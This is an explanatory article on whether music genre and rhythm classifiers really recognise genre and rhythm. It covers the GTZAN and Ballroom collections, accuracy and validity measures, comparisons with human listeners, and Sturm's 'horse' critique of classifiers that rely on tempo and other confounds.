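# Do music genre and rhythm classifiers recognise genre and rhythm?

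## How music classifiers work and what "human-level accuracy" means

Music genre recognition is the task of naming the genre of a piece of music, such as jazz, disco or reggae. In computing, it usually means writing a program that does this from a sound recording. Rhythm classification is a similar task, with labels such as waltz or cha cha. Both belong to music information retrieval, the branch of computing concerned with searching, sorting and describing music, and genre recognition has been one of its most studied problems. In *A Critical Survey of Research in Music Genre Recognition*, Green, Sturm and colleagues collected 560 publications on genre recognition, nearly all from 2013 to 2022, adding to the 467 in an earlier survey covering 1995 to 2012. A common motive for this research is that there is more recorded music than anyone has time to sort by hand.

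A music classifier is a program that takes a recording and returns one label from a fixed list. On standard test collections, some classifiers return the expected label about as often as people do. This accuracy doesn't show what in the sound led to the labels. Experiments since 2012 have shown that several high-scoring classifiers relied on something other than genre or rhythm.

### From recording to label

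A digital recording is a long list of numbers. Thirty seconds of mono sound at 22,050 samples per second is 661,500 numbers, and no single one indicates the genre. Classifiers therefore work in two stages, which Bob Sturm, a machine-listening researcher and persistent critic of how the field tests its programs, writes as two functions in *The "Horse" Inside* (2016). The first, the feature extractor, reduces the recording to a shorter set of measurements, called features. The second takes the features and returns a label.

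*Musical Genre Classification of Audio Signals* (Tzanetakis and Cook, 2002) presented an influential early design that reduced each half-minute excerpt to 30 numbers. Nineteen describe the texture of the sound: how bright it is, how noisy it is, and how fast its mix of frequencies changes. Six describe the beat. To get them, the program traces how the loudness rises and falls, slides a copy of that trace along the original, and notes the delays at which the two match best. A good match at a delay of three quarters of a second points to a pulse of 80 beats per minute. The last five summarise pitch.

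The second stage learns from labelled recordings, so nobody has to write rules defining each genre. In one version that Tzanetakis and Cook tried, the program estimates how the 30 numbers are spread within each genre, then assigns a new recording to the genre in which its numbers would be most likely. In another, it finds the labelled recordings most similar to the new one and uses the most common label among them.

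Newer classifiers learn more of their features through training. *ResMamba* (Zhang and Qu, 2026) gives a neural network a picture of the sound, 128 frequency bands high and 1,292 time steps wide, and the network learns its own features from it. The rhythm classifier that Sturm examined in 2016 falls between the older and newer designs. Its features are 800 numbers that measure how much a ten-second stretch of sound differs from copies of itself delayed by up to four seconds. A neural network uses these numbers to pick one of seven dances for each stretch, and the dance picked most often becomes the label.

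In all these designs, the classifier can use only the information its features keep, and training favours any of that information that correlates with the labels, whether or not a musician would consider it a sensible cue.

### Accuracy and chance

To test a classifier, researchers hold back some of the labelled recordings during training, run the trained classifier on them, and compare its output with the collection's labels, which are called the ground truth. Tzanetakis and Cook held back a random tenth of their recordings, trained on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

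Accuracy is the share of test recordings that get their ground-truth label. It is by far the most common measure in the field: Green and colleagues found it in 449 of the 545 experimental works in their survey. Where the classes differ in size, many researchers prefer normalised accuracy, which works out the share separately for each class and then averages. With K classes, n recordings in a class and m of them correct, it is

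A = (1/K) × (m₁/n₁ + m₂/n₂ + … + m_K/n_K)

A program that picks labels at random, giving each the same chance, will average 1/K on both accuracy and normalised accuracy. That is 10% for ten genres and 14.3% for seven dances. The two measures can differ when some classes have more recordings than others. Sturm's test set for the seven dances held 206 recordings, of which 52 were waltzes. A program that always returned "waltz", whatever the recording, would have an accuracy of 25.2%. Its normalised accuracy would be 14.3%, the same as random labelling, because it would get one class entirely right and six entirely wrong.

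Beating chance on normalised accuracy shows that a classifier's output depends on the recording in a way that correlates with the labels. Tzanetakis and Cook went further and concluded from it that their features carry information about genre "and therefore musical content in general". This follows only if nothing except musical content correlates with the labels in the collection.

### Tempo, metre and rhythmic pattern

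Much of the evidence about rhythm classifiers depends on the distinction between tempo, metre and rhythmic pattern. Tempo is the speed of the beat, in beats per minute (BPM). Metre is the regular grouping of beats into bars, such as three beats to a bar in a waltz. A rhythmic pattern is a repeated arrangement of note timings and accents within the metre.

A bar of three quarter notes followed by two eighth notes can be counted aloud as "one, two, three, four-and". Slowing it from 120 to 100 BPM lengthens each beat from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds and the whole bar from 2 to 2.4 seconds. Every gap between notes grows by a fifth, but the proportions between long and short notes stay the same and the bar still has four beats. Most listeners would call it the same rhythm, played slower.

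According to Sturm, the researchers behind the main rhythm collection gave this same pattern as typical of both the cha cha and the rumba. In the recordings, the rumbas sound much slower and sparser, and the pattern can be hard to hear behind the other instruments.

### Two test collections

That rhythm collection, Ballroom, holds 698 excerpts of about half a minute, each from the beginning of a track. Researchers downloaded them around 2004 from a website about ballroom dancing. Sturm counts the Viennese waltzes as waltzes, which gives seven labels: 175 waltzes, 111 cha chas, 98 rumbas, 86 sambas, 86 tangos, 82 quicksteps and 60 jives. Ballroom's creators wanted to test the idea that rhythmic patterns indicate particular genres. Sturm found at least 24 papers and dissertations that used Ballroom, and the best accuracies in those that used it for classification range from 66.9% to 96.1%.

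The GTZAN genre collection dates from the 2002 paper by Tzanetakis and Cook. It consists of 1,000 half-minute excerpts, 100 in each of ten genres: blues, classical, country, disco, hip hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock. The excerpts came from radio, compact discs and MP3 files, to deliberately vary the recording quality. The collection didn't identify artists or titles. About a decade later, Sturm produced the first list of them and catalogued repeated, mislabelled and distorted excerpts. The collection remained popular despite these problems. It appeared in 100 works up to 2012, more than any other public collection, and Green and colleagues found it in 254 of the 545 experimental works in their later survey.

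### Reported accuracy on GTZAN since 2002

Tzanetakis and Cook reached 61%. In 2006 James Bergstra and colleagues reported up to 83% with a method that combines many weak classifiers into one strong one. In 2009 Yannis Panagakis and colleagues reported 91%, and for a while the three results looked like steady progress.

The last of them was a mistake because the classification step accidentally included the true labels. Without them, the method scored about 60%. In *The GTZAN dataset*, Sturm (2013) marks six of the published GTZAN results, including this one, as wrong or challenged. Sturm also estimated that a perfect classifier would score about 94.5%, because some of the ground-truth labels look wrong. A program that scores much higher is probably reproducing errors in the labels.

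Later accuracy figures vary. The tutorial *Music Classification* (2021) says that researchers can quickly get above 90% or 95%, or even reach 100%, but that the faulty labels make a 100% result questionable. *Music Genre Classification* (2026), which is mainly about Nepali music, says the best methods usually reach 80–90%. In November 2026 Zhang and Qu reported 88.99%. They split GTZAN into five parts, tested on each in turn, and used no outside data or pretraining. The strongest earlier method in their comparison reached 88.64%. The gap is three or four recordings in a thousand, much smaller than the ±1.58 points that Zhang and Qu attach to their own result. These figures suggest that the state of the art is near 90%, and that small differences between the top systems are weak evidence of which is better. If Bergstra's 83% is a fair starting point, accuracy has risen by about six points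 in twenty years.

A classifier's accuracy depends on the collection it is trained and tested on as well as on its design. The architecture that got 88.99% on GTZAN got 64.52% when trained and tested on FMA-Small, a Free Music Archive collection whose genres and recordings differ from GTZAN's.

### The comparison with people

Researchers have compared classifiers with human listeners since GTZAN was introduced. Tzanetakis and Cook called their 61% accuracy comparable to human results. Four years later, according to Sturm, Bergstra and colleagues wondered whether programs were already "more efficient at learning genres than some people". Sturm also described one genre classifier's 82% accuracy as arguably human performance. Such remarks rest on only a few listening studies, which measured rather different things.

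Tzanetakis and Cook were referring to an experiment by David Perrott and Robert Gjerdingen on how fast people recognise genre, first presented in 1999 and published as *Scanning the Dial* (Gjerdingen and Perrott, 2008). Pálmason, Jónsson and colleagues describe the set-up in *Music Genre Classification Revisited*. Fifty-two university students heard excerpts from eight songs in each of ten genres and chose one of the ten labels. The ground truth came from three music sellers' web shops. With three seconds of sound, the students' answers matched the shops' labels about 70% of the time. With a quarter of a second, they matched 44% of the time according to Pálmason and colleagues, and 53% according to Tzanetakis and Cook. At that length, accuracy ranged from under 20% for blues to over 70% for classical.

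The 70% for people and the 61% for the program come from different recordings and different lists of genres. The students' list had dance, Latin and R&B where GTZAN has disco, metal and reggae. The students heard three seconds of each recording and the program had thirty, although Tzanetakis and Cook report that longer excerpts did not help the students. They conclude that the program is "not far away from the human performance", but their caveat that the differences in genres and data rule out a direct comparison deserves more weight than it has had.

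Lippens, Martens and De Mulder (2004), in *A comparison of human and automatic musical genre classification*, made a better comparison by studying people and programs on the same collection. They started with 160 songs whose existing labels they judged unsuitable. Twenty-seven listeners heard 30 seconds of each song and classified it as pop, rock, classical, dance, rap or "other", and the most common choice became the song's new ground-truth label. Individual listeners agreed with these labels 76% of the time on average, ranging from 57% to 86%.

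Two things make the listeners' 76% average look more impressive than it is. Each listener was scored against a majority that included their own vote, and 69 of the 160 songs ended up as pop, so anyone who answered "pop" every time would have scored 43%. Lippens and colleagues also made a cleaner set of 98 songs, keeping only those with at least 18 of the 27 votes for one of the five named genres. Average human accuracy on this set rose to 90% because the doubtful songs had been removed. It could not have fallen below 67%, since two thirds of the listeners had to agree on a song for it to be included. Alastair Craft and colleagues objected to this pruning, arguing that real collections contain ambiguous music. They proposed weighting a program's results by how much people disagree about each song.

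Seyerlehner, Widmer and Knees (2011), in *A Comparison of Human, Automatic and Collaborative Music Genre Classification*, later widened the comparison to include collaborative labelling.

Humans have been tested on part of GTZAN. Pálmason and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour classifier on the collection, which was 80.8% accurate, and played the 192 excerpts it got wrong to 20 people working in the Icelandic music industry, including musicians, DJs and producers. On average, these experts chose the GTZAN label for 59.1% of the excerpts. They often disagreed with one another, and a majority chose the GTZAN label for 12 of the 13 pop excerpts but only one of the eight metal ones. GTZAN labels Jimmy Cliff's "Many Rivers to Cross" as reggae, but 70% of the experts chose pop and the classifier chose classical.

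The program misclassified all of these excerpts, so it scores zero on them by construction, and Pálmason and colleagues warn against comparing the 59.1% with results from the older listening studies. If the experts had agreed with GTZAN's labels on all 808 excerpts they did not hear, the average expert would have scored about 92% on the whole collection, which gives a rough upper limit. The true figure is probably lower, and a classifier at 89% may well match or exceed it.

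Even so, a classifier and a listener would reach that score with very different preparation. Tzanetakis and Cook trained their program on 900 excerpts from the same collection they tested it on, while the Icelandic experts got a list of ten genre names. GTZAN files the seven Sting songs among the 192 under rock, but the experts were split between pop and jazz. A program trained on other Sting songs labelled "rock" has had examples of how the collection labels him. Accuracy therefore partly measures familiarity with the collection's conventions, which favours the program. "Human-level accuracy" on GTZAN means that a program reproduces one set of labels about as often as a person might, possibly for unrelated reasons.

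### Clever Hans and the "horse"

A horse named Hans is the classic case of giving right answers for an unrelated reason. In Germany around the turn of the twentieth century, he seemed able to add, subtract, multiply and divide. Anyone could give him a sum, and he would tap out the answer with a hoof. He could even answer questions written on a slate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation through controlled tests.

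Sturm recounts in *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* that Hans failed when he wore a blindfold or when nobody present knew the answer. Both conditions left a spoken sum just as easy but prevented Hans from seeing anyone who knew when the tapping should stop. Questioners tended to bow slightly as they asked a question and straighten up when the count was right, a movement so small that they did not know they were making it. Hans started tapping when they bowed and stopped when they straightened up.

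Giving Hans more sums would not have exposed his reliance on the questioner. He would have got those right too, as long as he could see a questioner who knew the answer, and each success would have looked like further proof that he could do arithmetic. Testing a classifier on more recordings from one collection has a similar limitation. If a property other than genre or rhythm, called a confound, goes with the labels throughout the collection, every test recording offers the same cue.

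In *On horses in MIR* (music information retrieval), Sturm (2014) defines a "horse" as a system that appears capable of a remarkable human feat, such as recognising genre from sound, but is "actually working by using irrelevant characteristics (confounds)". One of Sturm's examples is a rhythm classifier that had 88% accuracy on seven dances but did no better than chance once the tempo of the test recordings had changed slightly.

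Sturm adds that the word "horse" is "not meant to be an aspersion", because whether a horse is useful depends on the task. A program that relies on speed may work perfectly well for sorting more tracks from the same dance website, at the same speeds, but it would mislead someone who wants to study how rhythms differ between dances.

Sturm had posted this definition to the mailing list of a music-computing conference, and a reader, Thibault Langlois, replied that the problem was mostly the datasets. Langlois argued that it is very hard to avoid producing a horse when training on one of the usual small collections. If a system is instead trained on a very large separate collection and tested on the standard one, he said, a good score makes a horse less likely. This method catches confounds peculiar to one collection, such as the habits of a single labeller, but not those that both collections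 share. For example, if rumbas are slower than cha chas wherever people record them, a program that measures only speed will do well on both.

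## Deciding what the label means and which cues count

Speed is a relevant cue for a classifier if "rumba" means, in part, a dance at a certain speed, but it is a confound if the label means a rhythmic pattern, which a band can play at many speeds. Anyone who tests a classifier has to decide first which meaning applies, because researchers use the same accuracy figure to support three different claims: that a system labels the recordings in a collection correctly, that it recognises rhythm, and that it will recognise rhythm in other music.

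### Four kinds of validity

In 2023 Sturm and Arthur Flexer, a researcher in computational perception, took up this problem in *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research*. They use a scheme from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook on experiments, in which validity means the truth of a conclusion drawn from evidence. It makes little sense to call an experiment itself "valid", since the same experiment can justify a modest conclusion but not a bolder one.

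Their example is an ordinary experiment on Ballroom, which *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) describes more fully. They trained seven simple classifiers on 488 of the recordings and tested them on the other 210, keeping Viennese waltz as a separate eighth label. They represented each recording with 13 numbers, derived from how strongly new sounds start at each moment and how regularly those starts repeat. Accuracy ranged from 66.2% to 71.9%, compared with about 12% for random labelling.

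*Statistical conclusion validity* concerns whether two things are really related or only appear to be by chance. The comparison with random labelling leaves no doubt, because the probability that random labels would reach a normalised accuracy of even 60% is less than 10⁻⁸⁰.

The ranking of the seven classifiers is much less reliable. Two of them modelled each dance as a bell-shaped cloud of points, and the other five looked for the most similar training recordings. In the original split, the better cloud model tied with the best of the other five on accuracy and beat them on three further measures. When Sturm and Flexer repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits, this advantage vanished or reversed in more than 41% of them, so the original split alone is weak evidence that the cloud model is better.

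*Internal validity* is about whether an experiment can show what caused its result. Suppose doctors give one blood-pressure medicine to young patients and another to elderly ones. If the young patients improve more, nobody can tell whether the medicine or their age is responsible. Ballroom has the same flaw, because its recordings came from a website that sold music for dance competitions, and competition rules fix the speed of each dance. The label "rumba" therefore goes with a rhythm, a type of dancing and a narrow range of tempi, and a classifier might reach 72% using any of them. To test whether tempo mattered, Sturm and Flexer changed the speed of the test recordings by up to 15%, and all seven classifiers fell to chance level.

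*Construct validity* is the extent to which a measurement measures what it is meant to measure. A doctor can measure blood pressure by squeezing a blood vessel from outside the body with a known pressure and listening for the moment when the blood stops flowing. The reading is valid because physics relates the applied pressure at that moment to the pressure of the blood. Accuracy on Ballroom has no such connection to the ability to recognise rhythm, because a system can arrive at the labels in other ways. According to Sturm and Flexer, fixing this requires changing the experiment so that a system can succeed only by recognising rhythm. Better features or a different statistical test would not be enough.

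*External validity* concerns whether a causal conclusion holds elsewhere. For example, a medicine that works for patients in Germany may not work for people in Mexico, who eat and live differently. Sturm and Flexer ran their trained classifiers on 3,484 recordings that other researchers had downloaded from the same dance website as Ballroom, more than a decade later. Accuracies fell only slightly, to between 62.2% and 68.2%, so most of what the classifiers had learned from Ballroom still applied to the newer recordings. But these recordings came from the same website and served the same kind of dancing, so they may well share Ballroom's link between tempo and label.

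The three claims therefore need different evidence. Accuracy on held-back recordings is direct evidence that a system labels a collection correctly, provided the sample is large enough and the researchers made no mistakes. The claim that the system recognises rhythm also needs internal and construct validity, which require experiments that separate rhythm from whatever accompanies it. The claim about other music needs all of this plus a test on other music, preferably music in which tempo does not predict the label.

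Sturm and Flexer argue that the usual experiment supports no conclusion more general than "the system has learned something about the dataset", although a more general conclusion may still be true. They are right about the accuracy figure taken alone, but a tester who can look inside the system can sometimes conclude more. For example, the features in Sturm's 2016 rhythm classifier discard nearly all information about instruments and harmony, so Sturm could rule out instrument recognition before running any tests.

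Ballroom is small and old, and the seven classifiers are primitive by current standards. Sturm and Flexer anticipate this complaint and reply that neither more data nor a newer learning method removes the problem, and that a larger collection would first need an equally thorough study of its contents. They chose Ballroom because people have already studied its contents that thoroughly.

### What researchers have measured

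Very few researchers have separated these claims. *A survey of evaluation in music genre recognition* (Sturm, 2014) covers 467 works, 82% of which used accuracy as a measure. Of the 435 that contained experiments, 397 compared a system's labels for recordings with the ground truth. Only 12 works used human judges to assess a system's success.

Accuracy has become slightly less common as a measure. It appeared in 89% of the experimental works in Sturm's survey (385 of 435) and 82% of those in the follow-up survey by Green and colleagues. Sturm's own figure of 82% is a share of all 467 works, including reviews, so it isn't comparable with the later one. The main experimental design is still to compare a system's labels with the ground truth. The share of experimental works that do this rose from 91% to 94%, and nearly half of the newer ones, 264 of 545, used no other design.

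Sturm (2014), in *The State of the Art Ten Years After a State of the Art*, infers from this habit that the field has taken its task to be reproducing a collection's labels "by any means possible". That task is coherent, and if a researcher states it openly, no property counts as a confound, because any property that predicts the label may be used. It is a problem, however, if the same researcher then describes the result as recognising genre.

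Sturm has made this criticism repeatedly, with little effect. Green and colleagues found only 17 publications that engaged with it meaningfully when designing or interpreting experiments, and they knew of no publication that disputed it. The lack of dispute is weak evidence that the field agrees, because most of the works they surveyed don't cite any criticism of genre recognition.

### A system that recognises only the waltz

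Relying on accuracy can also lead researchers to throw away the better system. Sturm imagines one that has learned what makes a waltz a waltz. Every waltz in Ballroom has three beats to the bar and every other recording has two or four, so the system labels all the waltzes correctly and never mistakes another dance for a waltz. It has learned nothing about the other six dances and picks among them at random, which gives it a one-in-six chance of being right on each. Its expected normalised accuracy is

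A = (1 + 6 × 1/6) / 7 = 2/7 ≈ 28.6%

This is only twice the 14.3% that random labelling would get. On Sturm's test set of 52 waltzes and 154 other recordings, plain accuracy would be higher, about 38%, because waltzes are the largest class.

If a system properly recognises r of the seven dances and guesses among the rest, its normalised accuracy is (r + 1)/7, so it must recognise five dances to reach 86%. The rhythm classifier that Sturm examined in 2016 labelled 190 of the 206 test recordings correctly, or 92%, and his experiments indicate that it did so using something closely tied to tempo.

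Sturm thinks researchers would probably discard the waltz system in favour of that classifier, and that reviewers would let them. Tim Pohle and colleagues had similarly warned in 2009 that a better measure of musical similarity "might even yield lower accuracies".

A table of results by dance would show that the system found every waltz and labelled no other dance a waltz, which the average hides. But it would not show how the system recognised them. Slow waltzes are also the slowest music in ballroom competitions, so a program that measured only tempo could find them just as reliably.

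### Whether tempo is part of the dance

There is a serious case against the assumption so far that tempo is a confound. Simon Dixon, Fabien Gouyon and Gerhard Widmer, who introduced Ballroom in 2004, called tempo one of the most important features for determining dance genre, and systems did better on the collection when they used it. The rules of competitive dancing also support this case, since the World DanceSport Federation (WDSF) sets a permitted speed for each dance. Sturm gives the 2014 figures, but the WDSF has since revised its rulebook and now lists a 2026 edition.

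| Dance | Bars per minute | Beats per minute | Dance with an overlapping range (BPM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | 28–30 | 84–90 | none |
| Samba | 50–52 | 100–104 | rumba |
| Rumba | 25–27 | 100–108 | samba |
| Cha cha | 30–32 | 120–128 | tango |
| Tango | 31–33 | 124–132 | cha cha |
| Jive | 42–44 | 168–176 | Viennese waltz |
| Viennese waltz | 58–60 | 174–180 | jive |
| Quickstep | 50–52 | 200–208 | none |

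A dancer could reasonably say that a piece at 60 BPM is not a quickstep, whatever its rhythm. On this view, a classifier that measures tempo has learned one of the features that define a quickstep.

The table also shows how accurate a classifier could be using tempo alone. Suppose recordings follow these rules and their tempos are spread evenly across each range. A program that measures only tempo could return "samba" for everything between 100 and 104 BPM, "cha cha" between 124 and 128, and "waltz" between 174 and 176. It would misclassify half the rumbas, half the tangos and a quarter of the jives, and get everything else right. With the two waltzes under one label, its normalised accuracy would be 5.75/7, or 82%.

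Counting the beats in a bar would raise this further. Dividing beats by bars in the table gives two beats per bar for samba and four for rumba, and three for Viennese waltz and four for jive, so the count distinguishes the dances in each pair. Cha cha and tango both have four, so a program that measured tempo and metre perfectly still could not tell them apart between 124 and 128 BPM. But it would average 6.5/7, or 93%, without using any rhythmic pattern.

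Sturm gives four replies to the idea that reliance on tempo makes little difference. The first is that people who study rhythm usually treat it separately from tempo, though the two may be closely connected. Dixon and colleagues designed their rhythmic-pattern features so that tempo would not affect them, and André Holzapfel and Yannis Stylianou compared rhythms with a technique that stretches one to fit the other. This is good evidence about the word "rhythm", especially since some of it comes from the people who stressed the importance of tempo. It is less convincing about the names of dances. Waltz and Viennese waltz both have three beats to the bar, and the obvious difference in the rules is that the Viennese waltz is about twice as fast. Sturm merged the two labels, so his test did not separate the two dances whose names most plausibly include tempo in their meaning.

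He also argues that the rules determine which music a competition may use, not what the music should be called. He suggests that they exist to balance skill against difficulty and were not derived from a survey of how musicians play. Several recordings in Ballroom are labelled with a dance's name even though they fall outside its permitted ranges.

The rules of a country-western dance council support him here. In UCWDC's *Couples and ProAm/ProPro Music Tempos in Beats Per Minute* (2024), most newcomers dance East Coast Swing at 126 to 136 BPM and the higher divisions at 134 to 144, so the speed of the same dance depends on who is competing. But the council also sets an overall range of 126 to 144 BPM, so speed still matters to what counts as suitable music for the dance. Each dance seems to have a range of normal speeds that is wider than any one rule and partly overlaps with the ranges of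 neighbouring dances.

Sturm also complains that the objection changes the goal after the fact. Dixon and colleagues made Ballroom to study rhythmic patterns, so a researcher who finds that a system relies on tempo can't then claim that the task was always to sort dance music. This argument works against anyone who claimed to have a rhythm recogniser, but the stated goal has varied from the start. Dixon and colleagues called the labels both "style" and "genre", and Thomas Lidy and Andreas Rauber, who used the collection in several papers, described their aim as sorting pieces into a given list of genres. Sturm's complaint doesn't apply to researchers who stated that aim at the outset.

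His last reply is that a system that tracks tempo, however accurate, will be of little use to someone who needs to find or compose the rhythmic patterns of ballroom dances. This is true, but it applies only to users who want rhythmic patterns.

Together, the replies show that tempo is a poor substitute for rhythm, but not that it is irrelevant to the dance. A system may reasonably use tempo as one of several cues and still count as a ballroom dance classifier. But if nearly all its accuracy comes from tempo, the claim that it recognises rhythmic patterns is not justified.

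Even if tempo is part of the label's definition, a classifier is wrong if its output changes to "tango" when a cha cha is sped up from 122 to 126 BPM, because both tempos are within the permitted range for cha cha. Changes of about this size often altered the output of the classifier that Sturm examined in 2016.

### Genre labels and things outside the sound

Dances at least have a rulebook, but genres have no agreed equivalent, and scholars of genre doubt that anyone could write one. Sturm contrasts two accounts. In 1980 the musicologist Franco Fabbri described a genre as a set of musical events "governed by a definite set of socially accepted rules". On this account, different communities can have different rules, but within a given community it makes sense to ask which genre a piece belongs to. John Frow, writing about literature, sees genre as a changing set of conventions that people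 use to produce and interpret things. For example, a reader treats a text as a scientific article partly because of how it is written and partly because of where it appears, and could read the same text as a newspaper column in another setting. Applied to music, this would mean that people use genres to make sense of pieces, and that pieces don't themselves belong to genres.

Most classifiers are built on an even simpler assumption than Fabbri's account, that each recording has one genre as an animal has one species. Green and colleagues surveyed 560 publications and found 36 that cited genre theory, of which ten did more than cite it. Those ten pointed out that genres have social roots as well as a sound, that different groups draw the boundaries differently, and that the boundaries change over time, all of which bears directly on testing.

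Researchers have often used the Latin Music Dataset to test genre classifiers. Two professional dance teachers, each with over ten years' experience, chose its recordings according to how people dance to them. Sturm notes that the published descriptions of its genres refer to culture, geography, subject matter and dance moves. A program that receives only sound has no direct access to most of that. It can reproduce the labels only through audible properties that happen to accompany the dancing or the culture, so some of its cues will be stand-ins even when it works as intended.

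In the listening studies, people chose the expected labels far more often than chance would predict, which is evidence that genre is not arbitrary and that some cues are better than others. Agreement depends heavily on the task, though. Sturm and Flexer cite a study by Seyerlehner and colleagues in which people sorted songs into 19 genres, with success rates from 26% to 71%.

A reasonable test for most candidate cues is whether a member of the community that uses the label could notice the cue and would treat it as a reason to apply the label. Instruments, singing style, lyrics and typical rhythms pass easily. A frequency too low for anyone to hear fails, even if every reggae recording in a collection contains it, because it cannot be part of how listeners understand reggae. Production style is harder to judge, because one listener might consider the sound of a late-1970s studio part of disco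 while another considers it only a sign of the recording's age. A tester who calls such a cue a confound has to specify whose idea of disco the system is supposed to follow.

Because genres change, a mismatch with the ground truth is also not always a failure. *Inaccurate Prediction or Genre Evolution?* studied 69,427 hip hop, pop, rock and folk songs released on a Chinese music platform between 2009 and 2019. It trained classifiers on songs from different years, used each to label all the songs, and took the pattern of errors as a sign that Chinese hip hop had changed in style over the period. A change in recording equipment or in how the platform processed its files could produce similar errors, so this conclusion needs some evidence that the classifiers were responding to style.

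Sturm proposes that a system should imitate the human ability to organise, recognise, distinguish and imitate genres, which is much more demanding than matching labels. For instance, it should be able to explain why a piece doesn't sound like blues, or play a piece by Bach as if it were blues. Few applications need all of this, but the proposal is useful because it lists abilities that people who understand a genre have and that measuring accuracy doesn't test.

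### What the intended use settles

Some disputes about cues disappear once the tester says what the system is for. Sturm defines a use case by specifying the music, the form of the recordings, the descriptions the system may return, and the criteria for success. His example is Shazam, the song-identification service. The music consists of the exact recordings in its database, the input is ten seconds of sound, and the output is a title, an artist and other details of the track. Success could mean naming the right recording in a noisy room or increasing revenue from music sales. Neither criterion requires Shazam to understand music, so the tester doesn't need to ask whether it does.

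Genre research is rarely this specific about its intended use. Green and colleagues found 155 publications that cited applications, 106 in the music industry and 49 for end users, but often in vague terms. Another 103 mentioned no practical use and justified the work by noting that others had worked on the same problem. Without a stated use, no one can decide whether relying on tempo is a defect.

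A dance teacher might want to sort a thousand unlabelled tracks from ballroom compilations for next week's classes. A "horse" that relies on tempo could work well here, because the tracks are all ballroom music, the producers kept to competition speeds, and a few mistakes do no harm. A tempo meter and a copy of the competition rules could also work, and their failures would be easier to foresee, since the teacher would know to check anything between 124 and 128 BPM by ear.

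The same system can mislabel a recording if the teacher changes its speed. Suppose the teacher slows a cha cha from 124 to 106 BPM so that beginners can keep up, then files the slower version with the same program. The rules allow only rumba at that speed, so a program that followed them would label it rumba, even though the class would still be dancing a cha cha. "Useful to a dance teacher" is therefore too vague to test, and a better description would specify whether the recordings keep their usual speed.

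A scholar tracing the pattern of three quarter notes and two eighth notes through an archive would want the cha chas and rumbas that contain it grouped together, whatever their tempo. A program that classifies by tempo separates them and groups the faster cha chas with tangos. Even if the program were 93% accurate on Ballroom, the scholar would still have to listen to every recording to find the pattern.

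## Finding other cues that predict the labels

Before testing a classifier, it is useful to find out how many ways there are to get the labels right, which requires no access to the classifier. A tester reads how the recordings were collected, listens to them, and trains a few simple programs that each use only one cue. The Ballroom collection, which has been studied thoroughly, is a good one to practise on.

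### Where the recordings came from

Ballroom's recordings are short music samples from a dance website. *Probabilistic Combination of Features for Music Classification* (Flexer, Gouyon and colleagues, 2006) describes them as low-quality files in Real Audio, an early streaming format, compressed almost 22-fold. *Towards Characterisation of Music via Rhythmic Patterns* (Dixon, Gouyon and Widmer, 2004) reports that the files had sampling rates of 44,100, 16,000 or 11,025 samples per second.

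The sampling rates are a possible confound. A file with 11,025 samples per second can't hold frequencies above about 5,500 Hz. If the website had stored most of its tangos at that rate, a program could have recognised them by their lack of high frequencies. Dixon and colleagues don't give the rates for each dance, so this is only a possibility to check.

Later descriptions of a collection can be unreliable. *Harmony-Aware Music-driven Motion Synthesis with Perceptual Constraint on UGC Datasets* (2025), which is about generating dance movements from music, uses Ballroom as test music and describes it as background music from online dance videos, but the creators of Ballroom describe it as audio samples. The creators' own papers also differ slightly. In *Evaluating rhythmic descriptors for musical genre classification* (2004), Gouyon, Dixon and colleagues count 97 rumbas and 111 slow waltzes,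 while Dixon and colleagues count 98 and 110, so one excerpt may have changed label.

### The patterns a program was supposed to learn

To test their idea that rhythmic patterns indicate genre, Dixon and colleagues chose ballroom music because listeners largely agree on its labels.

Their example is a pair of one-bar patterns, one typical of cha cha and the other more likely in a rumba. Both use three quarter notes and two eighth notes, but in different orders. The original paper presents them as two patterns, although Sturm describes them as a single pattern shared by both dances. The rumba pattern is somewhat syncopated, meaning that it stresses moments between the main beats, and the cha cha pattern is not. A program that only counts the gaps between notes can't tell the patterns apart, because it ignores the order of the gaps.

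Sturm listened to the collection and wrote out some typical patterns. Many cha chas repeat a two-bar pattern with a cowbell on every beat, a guiro (a scraped gourd) on beats one and three, and syncopated piano or brass notes held over the bar line. Rumbas often have only guitar, clave, conga and shakers, with an occasional sweep of chimes. Jives and quicksteps use swung notes, where the first half of each beat lasts longer than the second. The pattern of three quarter notes and two eighth notes also appears in many tangos, so it would not be enough to identify a cha cha.

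Dixon and colleagues tested how well patterns alone predict the labels. Their program traced the loudness of each bar using the same number of points per bar, so that tempo made no difference. It sorted each excerpt's bars into four groups of similar shape and used the average of the largest group as the excerpt's pattern. A person had corrected the position of the first bar where necessary.

The best classifier using these patterns was 50.1% accurate on eight labels, compared with 15.9% for always choosing the most common label. The classifier labelled only 23 of the 65 Viennese waltzes correctly and labelled 30 as slow waltzes, which makes sense because the two dances often share patterns.

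Better methods may get more out of the patterns. Sturm lists 85.5% and 86.9% as the highest accuracies in two papers by Holzapfel and Stylianou, whose method also ignores tempo. The 50% therefore shows what one early program could extract, and is probably well below the accuracy possible from rhythm alone.

### Tempo

The tempi in Ballroom cluster by dance, as expected from the competition rules. Gouyon and colleagues gave a classifier only the annotated tempo, which the website supplied with each excerpt. The classifier copied the label of the training excerpt with the closest tempo and was 82.3% accurate.

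They also trained a decision tree, which splits the tempo scale at a few cut-off points, and kept it small so that it would not memorise individual recordings. It was 78.6% accurate with these rules:

| Annotated tempo (BPM) | Label returned |
|---|---|
| Below 91 | Waltz |
| 96–102 | Samba |
| 102–104 | Rumba |
| 104–124 | Cha cha |
| 124–141 | Tango |
| 141–176 | Jive |
| 176–180 | Viennese waltz |
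| Above 180 | Quickstep |

The most frequent confusions were between rumba and samba and between tango and cha cha. The nearest-neighbour program labelled 17 of the 97 rumbas as sambas.

These figures depend on someone supplying the right tempo. When Gouyon and colleagues computed the tempo from the audio instead, accuracy fell to 51.7% with the better of two tempo trackers and 41.2% with the other. Both trackers often gave half or twice the annotated tempo, a mistake people also make when tapping along. Two years later, Flexer and colleagues reached 58.6% with a different tracker.

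Gouyon and Dixon (2004), in *Dance Music Classification*, built a system that allows for tempo errors of a factor of two. It computes the tempo, finds the two or three dances plausible at that tempo, half of it or double it, and passes the excerpt to a classifier trained to separate only those dances. Accuracy was 67.6% with the computed tempo and 82.1% with the annotated one. Slow waltzes had the lowest accuracy. About three quarters of them went to a classifier that could not return "waltz", because the tempo tracker relied on drum-like attacks, which waltzes often lack.

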